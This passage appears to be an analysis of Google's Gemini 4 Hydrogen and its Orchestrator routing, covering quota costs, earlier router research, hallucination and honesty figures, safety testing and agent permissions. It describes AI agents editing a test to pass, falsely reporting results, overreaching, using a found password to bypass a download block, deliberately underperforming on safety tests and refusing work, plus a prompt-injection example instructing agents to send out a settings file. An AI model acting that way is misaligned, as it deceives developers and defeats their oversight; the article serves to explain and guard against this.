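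If an Orchestrator attempt uses 76% as much quota as a Carbon attempt, Orchestrator saves quota per success only if its success rate is more than 76% of Carbon's. Carbon scored 64% on version 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's tests, so Orchestrator would have to succeed on at least 49% of tasks, 15 points below Carbon's score. If Google ran about 66 tasks once with each system, luck alone could produce a gap of around 17 points, so the test could miss a loss of quality big enough to cancel the saving.

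The number of tasks also affects how reliable the 24% figure is. Long agent jobs use far more tokens than short ones, so an average over a few dozen tasks can depend on two or three runaway jobs. A range across repeated runs would show how stable the saving is, but neither account gives a range or a task count.

They also don't compare Orchestrator with Hydrogen alone, which is the comparison a cost-conscious developer most needs. On the Intelligence Index, Hydrogen at its high setting costs 76% less per task than Carbon, while Orchestrator costs 24% less. Hydrogen by itself scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. If Orchestrator scored only a few points higher, most of the extra quota it uses would not be worthwhile. If it scored 75%, the extra quota would be easy to justify for work where a person has to check every attempt.

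Neon has since weakened the case for Orchestrator. Applying Google's percentages to Carbon's results on the Intelligence Index gives an estimate for Orchestrator of about $5.90 and 26.6 minutes per task. Neon at its high setting matches Carbon's score for less than $3.88 and in 15.1 minutes per task, and it beat Carbon on the Coding Agent Index. If quota use follows token prices, an Ultra subscriber could therefore save more quota with Neon than with Orchestrator.

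A subscriber can test this by running the same set of old bugs with Carbon, Hydrogen, Neon and Orchestrator, then comparing the quota used per correct fix. The /usage command in Antigravity's command-line tool shows the remaining quota, which the subscriber can check before and after each run.

### How much work a 24% saving moves

Google's figure can be turned into a rough estimate of how much work Hydrogen took over. Hydrogen's token prices are 37.5% of Carbon's standard prices. Suppose quota follows price, and a step takes the same number of tokens with either model. If *x* is the share of Carbon's original spending that moves to Hydrogen, then

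1 − *x* + 0.375*x* = 0.76

which gives *x* = 0.24/0.625 = 0.384, or about 38%. Carbon would still do more than 60% of the work, and Hydrogen would account for only 19% of the quota that the task now used. On these assumptions, Orchestrator is mainly Carbon with some help, and not a cheap model that occasionally asks for advice.

The result depends on how many tokens Hydrogen needs for the steps it takes over:

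| Hydrogen's tokens, compared with Carbon's for the same steps | Share of Carbon's spending that must move |
|---|---|
| 36% fewer | 32% |
| The same | 38% |
| 50% more | 55% |

The first row uses the difference between the two models' runs on the Intelligence Index at high.

The result depends even more on the assumed prices. When Google published it in November, Carbon was on its promotional rate and Hydrogen cost 75% as much per token. At that ratio, a 24% saving would require 96% of the spending to move to Hydrogen, which is unlikely when Carbon does the investigation and planning. Either quota doesn't follow the promotional price, or Hydrogen needed many fewer tokens.

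The time saving gives a partial check on the 38%. Carbon writes about 57 tokens per second, and published readings for Hydrogen include 150 and 201. At those speeds, moving 38% of the output to Hydrogen would reduce the time spent generating text by 24% to 28%. Google's 19% saving is lower because a faster model doesn't shorten builds or test runs. The two figures are consistent if commands and other waiting took between a fifth and a third of the original time.

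### Routers and cascades before Orchestrator

Researchers were combining cheap and expensive models well before coding agents became common. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first, a small scoring program estimates whether the answer is reliable, and a more expensive model gets the question only if the score is too low. The cascade matched the accuracy of GPT-4, the best model tested, and cut costs by up to 98%.

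*RouteLLM* (Ong and colleagues, 2024) instead chose the model before either had answered. Its routers were trained on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and sent a question to the strong model when the weak one seemed likely to lose. In some tests they cut costs by more than half without lowering quality. Google's complaint about static routers applies to this design when it routes a whole agent task, but *RouteLLM* dealt with individual questions, where the prompt contains most of the information a router needs.

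A cascade is a useful standard for judging Orchestrator because a developer can set one up with almost no software. Hydrogen attempts the whole task, and Carbon starts again from the original code if the result fails its tests. If *h* is Hydrogen's cost per attempt as a share of Carbon's, and *s* is its success rate, the average cost as a share of Carbon's is

*h* + (1 − *s*)

With equal token counts and Hydrogen's 57% success rate, this is 0.375 + 0.43 = 0.805, a saving of 19.5%. With the costs from the Intelligence Index, *h* is 0.24 and the saving is 33%. So a plain cascade could save about as much as Orchestrator, or more, but it will accept any wrong answer that the developer's tests miss.

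Newer systems make choices during the task. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a central orchestrator selects the relevant context, tools and model at each step, then creates a new agent to carry it out. With a Gemini 3 model, it achieved a 16.28% relative improvement over the strongest baseline across GAIA (general assistant tasks), SWE-Bench (real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench. An improvement of that size would raise a baseline of 50% to about 58%. The result shows that step-by-step delegation can raise success rates, but it doesn't measure how much a cheaper model can save.

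Blackbox AI's *Orchestrator–Executor* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, closer to Google's, in which a strong model plans and verifies and a cheaper model writes the code. The company, which sells coding agents, says this raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 58.4 to 69.7. 葉 describes Carbon coming back when Hydrogen is stuck, but Blackbox's strong model also checks work that looks finished, which could catch some of the hidden faults that automated tests miss. With Aleinikov's token counts, a final turn from Carbon would cost about 46 cents even if it had to read the whole record afresh. Checking a hundred changes would then cost about $46, so the checks would save money if they prevented even one $100 repair.

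In a less successful experiment, the software company Quesma tested four Claude models with fixed roles on Terminal-Bench 2.1. One model planned and delegated but never edited files. The system solved 78% of the tasks and came seventh, at roughly twice the cost of the best single-model entry. The test cost $1,178 in total, partly because the most expensive model ended up in the role with the most work. The system would have come third if its instructions had not led a worker model to refuse tasks.

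When Quesma's orchestrator made more than six hand-offs, it spent nearly four times as much and succeeded half as often, so each success cost almost eight times as much. A high number of hand-offs was a strong sign that the task was going badly, and limiting them could have saved money. The hand-offs didn't necessarily cause the failures, since hard tasks tend to produce both.

### What a switch costs

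Each switch between models adds to the cost because Hydrogen can't reuse Carbon's cached results. If the record is 80,000 tokens long, Hydrogen's first turn costs 11.4 cents more than it would with a full cache. When Orchestrator switches back to Carbon, Carbon has to process everything added since its last turn.

Based on Aleinikov's counts, each turn that moves to Hydrogen saves 9.5 cents. It also adds 10,000 tokens that Carbon must later read at its full input price, which costs 3.8 cents. The net saving is 5.7 cents per turn, so Hydrogen has to run for two turns to recover the cost of the switch. If Carbon's cache has expired in the meantime, rereading the first 80,000 tokens costs another 30.4 cents, and breaking even takes more than seven turns. Switching to Hydrogen for a single edit and then returning to Carbon would therefore cost more than staying with Carbon.

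These prices apply to developers who pay by the token. It is unclear how heavily rereading counts towards a subscriber's quota, but Google still has to do the computation, and the developer still has to wait for it.

Passing on less text lowers the cost. Carbon could give Hydrogen a plan and a few excerpts totalling 8,000 tokens, which Hydrogen can read for 1.2 cents. *AOrchestra* selects context for each new agent this way. But Carbon might leave out something useful because it seemed unimportant. If Carbon had already ruled out the invoice template but didn't say so in the plan, Hydrogen might spend three turns investigating it again.

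Orchestrator also has to recognise when Hydrogen is stuck. The same test failing three times is a fairly clear sign, and so is an agent that repeatedly makes and undoes the same edit. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, warns that such loops and caching errors can have a major effect on the bill. imec found that the combination of harness and model could double the cost of a resolved task, from $0.35 to $0.70.

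Orchestrator wastes Hydrogen turns if it switches to Carbon too late, and Carbon turns if it switches too early. A Hydrogen turn costs 5.7 cents, so it makes sense to let Hydrogen try a few times before paying for Carbon to read the record. Switching earlier makes more sense when a developer is waiting for the result.

Some failures give Orchestrator no signal to bring Carbon back. For example, if Hydrogen can't make the new invoice test pass, it might change the expected date in the test to match the wrong output. Every test would then pass, and the task would look finished. 葉 doesn't explain how Orchestrator detects a bottleneck, so it is hard to judge how well it would handle a case like this. I expect it to do best on projects with thorough tests, and worst on changes where only a person can tell whether the result is right.

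### Who decides which model does the work

In *Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen Turns Model Choice Into a Routing Decision* (DevOps.com), Smith (2026) says teams should weigh Orchestrator's savings against token prices, benchmark performance and the growing importance of controlling routing decisions. Google makes those decisions in Orchestrator, supplies both models and sets the quota.

Google and the developer usually both benefit when Orchestrator chooses Hydrogen. It is probably cheaper for Google to run, and the developer gets more done before the quota runs out. But when Hydrogen is slightly too weak for a step, Google still saves on computing while the developer loses time or has to repair the mistake. There is no evidence that Google makes Orchestrator favor Hydrogen in these cases, but a subscriber who sees only the finished change would find it hard to tell if it did.

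Choosing the model directly also makes faults easier to trace. If a payment program starts charging customers twice, the team will want to know which model wrote the faulty line, which plan it followed and what else it changed that week. A team that selects Carbon for every payment task already knows which model wrote the line, but a team using Orchestrator needs a log of each switch. It also needs to know when Google changes the routing, because a new rule could change the quality of the code even if the menu option stays the same.

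Developers can also select a model themselves. Copes (2026) notes in *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* that the app offers Claude models too, and that using one sends the prompts and relevant code to Anthropic. Orchestrator uses only Google's models, Carbon and Hydrogen, which is simpler for a company that has approved only one supplier to receive its code. But Orchestrator won't pass a step to a rival's model when that model would be cheaper or better. A team that wants that option has to switch models by hand or build its own router.

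## Fabricated claims, safety testing and agent permissions

An agent can also mislead a developer by reporting test results it never obtained, as well as by changing a test to match a wrong answer. Suppose the invoice tests never start because a package is missing, but Hydrogen then reports that they all passed. Every later call includes that report, and Hydrogen might go on to delete the old date function and adapt three other files to the new one. By the time somebody notices that German invoices are still wrong, several changes depend on the faulty one.

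Longer jobs are more likely to contain a false report. If a model makes one on 1% of its turns, and the errors are independent, a 30-turn job has a 26% chance of containing at least one.

A low price adds to the problem because developers can afford to run more jobs. If a team's agents make a fifth as many false reports per job but the team runs five times as many jobs, the team gets as many false reports as before, with no more people to catch them. Google's hosted Antigravity agent, which uses Hydrogen by default, can also work in the background with nobody watching.

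A harness can catch the simplest cases. Test programs normally return a code that shows whether the tests passed, and the harness can compare that code with the model's message. It is harder to check a statement like "no other file uses this function", which might be based on a search that found nothing because the model misspelt the name.

### The fivefold drop in fabricated claims

Google says that Hydrogen makes over five times fewer fabricated claims than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Press accounts differ on what counts as a fabricated claim. 송 describes invented content that isn't true, while HelenTech describes claims without a basis. If an agent says that the tests pass without having run them, and they do pass, its claim is true but has no basis. Only HelenTech's description covers this case, which a developer would want to know about.

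Both articles also say Hydrogen handles failed tool calls and empty search results better, which suggests Google had agent work in mind as well as factual questions. But 송 attributes the figure to Google's own evaluations without naming the test or giving either model's rate.

The missing rates matter a lot because a fivefold drop could take false reports from 10% of turns to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%. In a 30-turn job, the chance of at least one false report would still be about 45% at a rate of 2%, but only about 6% at 0.2%.

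Hydrogen also writes less, which could explain a small part of the drop at most, and only if Google counted claims per task. Google's partners saw at most 23% fewer tokens, which would cut the number of claims by a factor of about 1.3 if claims fell in proportion.

A developer can roughly estimate Hydrogen's rate of false reports by deliberately breaking the test program and checking whether the model reports the failure. At 57 cents a session, 20 trials cost $11.40. But even 20 trials without a false report would be compatible with a rate of almost 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a false report, which would cost $171.

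### Hallucination rates for Argon and Carbon

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test provides an outside measure of a related problem. It asks factual questions, which the model can decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

In September, Artificial Analysis reported how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions they didn't answer correctly. The rate was 15% for Argon, 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Out of every 100 questions, Argon answered about 50 correctly and 7 or 8 incorrectly, and declined about 42. Astra answered more correctly, about 63, but also gave more than twice as many wrong answers, about 19, and declined about 18.

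A model can lower its rate by declining to answer more often, and one that declined every question would score 0%. Argon's accuracy was five points lower than that of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so it may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

Carbon's rate is lower still, at 4.2%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this was the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Voss's statement that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time probably overstates the problem. If the rate is defined the same way as Argon's, Carbon gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. Carbon's figure comes from version 1.1 of the test, so it may not be directly comparable with Argon's.

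Both results are for larger models in the same family as Hydrogen. Artificial Analysis must have run AA-Omniscience on Hydrogen too, because the test is part of the Intelligence Index, and Hydrogen's own score would be better evidence.

Even a good score would give a developer only part of the information they need. Answering from memory is similar to writing a call to a library function without looking it up, and an invented function name usually causes an error the first time the program runs. A false report about a test is a different failure, because the correct information is already in the record or the model can get it by running one command.

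The two could still have a common cause. Voss cites a 2025 OpenAI paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which argues that training rewards confident answers but not accurate expressions of uncertainty. If training also rewards messages that claim success more than messages that report a dead end, an agent could learn to claim success regardless of what happened.

### Overreach, shortcuts and blocked tasks

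Google also compared how often Hydrogen and Flash misbehave as agents. 송 gives the results, all from Google's own evaluations. The last column converts them to a common scale.

| Behaviour | Hydrogen compared with Flash | Share of Flash's rate that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | Over 5 times fewer | Under 20% |
| Doing more than the user asked | Up to 81% less | At least 19% |
| Doing less than the user asked | Up to 79% less | At least 21% |
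| Unintended actions and shortcuts in tool use and coding | 12 times fewer | About 8% |
| Getting round permission limits when a task is blocked or impossible | Up to 2 times less likely | At least 50% |

The smallest improvement is in the behaviour that could do the most damage, which is getting round limits that people set deliberately. For example, if Hydrogen needs a package to run the invoice tests but the developer has blocked downloads, it should report the block and stop, not use a password it finds in a settings file to reach another server. "Up to" also means that the halving is Google's best result, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

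The drop in overreach should make Hydrogen's work easier to review. HelenTech reports that Hydrogen corrects the necessary lines without rewriting unrelated files. A reviewer can check a 20-line change much more carefully than one spread over 15 files.

Hydrogen also scored 96.7% on Google's internal test of agent honesty. If the score is the share of cases with an honest report, about 33 in every 1,000 cases had a dishonest report. The rate in everyday work could be lower, since a test like this probably concentrates on situations where a model is more likely to hide a failure. A team running a thousand unattended jobs would still need a way to find the dishonest reports.

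### Safety tests on the Gemini 4 family

Google has a separate process for severe risks. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the capability levels at which a model could pose such risks without extra safeguards. It commits Google to detecting when a model reaches one of these levels and to preparing measures in advance. Google DeepMind publishes the full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, short documents on a model's training, tests and limits.

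For Argon, Google did this in detail. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced Google's approach on 13 October, the day paying developers got access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers these areas:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control, which includes a model's contribution to AI research and its tendency to cheat or overreach

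Outside testers took part in the first three. The weapons assessment also covers whether Argon could have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which would make a low score falsely reassuring. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people stay involved.

A search found no equivalent documents for Hydrogen. Google may have them, but it is unclear whether Google tested Hydrogen separately against the framework's thresholds or relied on its work on Argon.

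Relying on Argon's test results would be fairly reasonable for dangerous capabilities. Hydrogen scores about the same as Argon on the Intelligence Index, so if Argon can't give much help with a biological weapon, Hydrogen probably can't either. But only their overall scores match, and at xhigh Hydrogen scores four points higher than Argon. A separate test would matter most for cybersecurity, because Hydrogen is strong at command-line work and, as Riley reported, was released without the early access for defenders.

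The argument is much weaker for cheating and overreach, which depend on how Google trained each model. A less capable model may well be more likely to take a shortcut, especially when it can't solve the problem properly.

The same goes for resistance to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the model in text it will process. For example, a package's documentation might contain a line telling AI agents to send the project's settings file to a web address before running the tests. The harness adds the documentation to the same record as the developer's request, and the model has to treat the documentation as information and the request as an instruction. An agent that reads dozens of files and web pages gives an attacker many opportunities. For somebody choosing a coding agent, Hydrogen's failure rate on such attacks would be more useful than any of Argon's weapons results.

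### Easier reasoning to read

A reviewer can find some of these problems in Hydrogen's written reasoning, which LeMagIT considers easier to read than before, though long. It can contain an assumption that the final message leaves out. For example, Hydrogen might write in its reasoning that it couldn't open the regional settings and would treat every date as American, then end with "Fixed the date bug". A reviewer who sees the assumption knows which invoices to check.

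The reasoning is far too long to read in full, however. The ten-turn session has 60,000 output tokens, which would be about 45,000 words, or three hours of reading, if nearly all of them were reasoning in ordinary English. A developer can instead search for words like "assume" and "failed", or have another model look for problems. Having Carbon read 60,000 tokens would cost 24 cents at its December input price of $4 per million.

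Clear reasoning can also be misleading, because it may leave out some of what caused an action. If a hidden instruction recommends a particular package, Hydrogen could install it and write only that the package is fast. A reviewer would then be unable to detect the attack from the explanation, which would seem sensible.

The model's reasoning is more useful for finding problems, such as a skipped test, than for ruling them out. Even when nothing in it looks suspicious, the developer still needs the harness's log of which commands ran and what they returned.

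### Limits outside the model

Permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can do, regardless of what the model writes. A permission rule makes the harness refuse certain actions or wait for a person to approve them. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that contains only what the job needs, such as a copy of the project without passwords or network access. In the blocked-package example, Hydrogen could look for a way around the block, but it would find no password in the sandbox.

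Approving every command is safe in principle but expensive. If a job has 30 commands and each takes 15 seconds to check, a developer paid $80 an hour spends $10 of working time on approvals. The tokens for 30 of Aleinikov's turns cost $1.71. People who approve dozens of harmless commands also tend to stop reading them, so they may approve one that deletes a folder without noticing.

It is usually better to let the agent read files, edit its copy of the code and run tests freely inside a sandbox. Approval can then be required for the few actions that reach outside it, such as installing packages, sending data, changing a live database or merging code into the main project. A sandbox doesn't make the code correct, and a faulty payment function can run there without visible problems. Somebody still has to review the change, or at least the tests meant to catch the fault.

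When Google launched Antigravity in November 2025, developers could choose whether its agent ran terminal commands automatically or asked first. Defaults can change with any update and may differ between the app, the command-line tool and the hosted agent, so a developer should check the current settings before leaving Hydrogen to work alone. One easy check is to ask the agent to create an empty file outside the project folder. If it does so without asking for approval, it can probably change other things there too.
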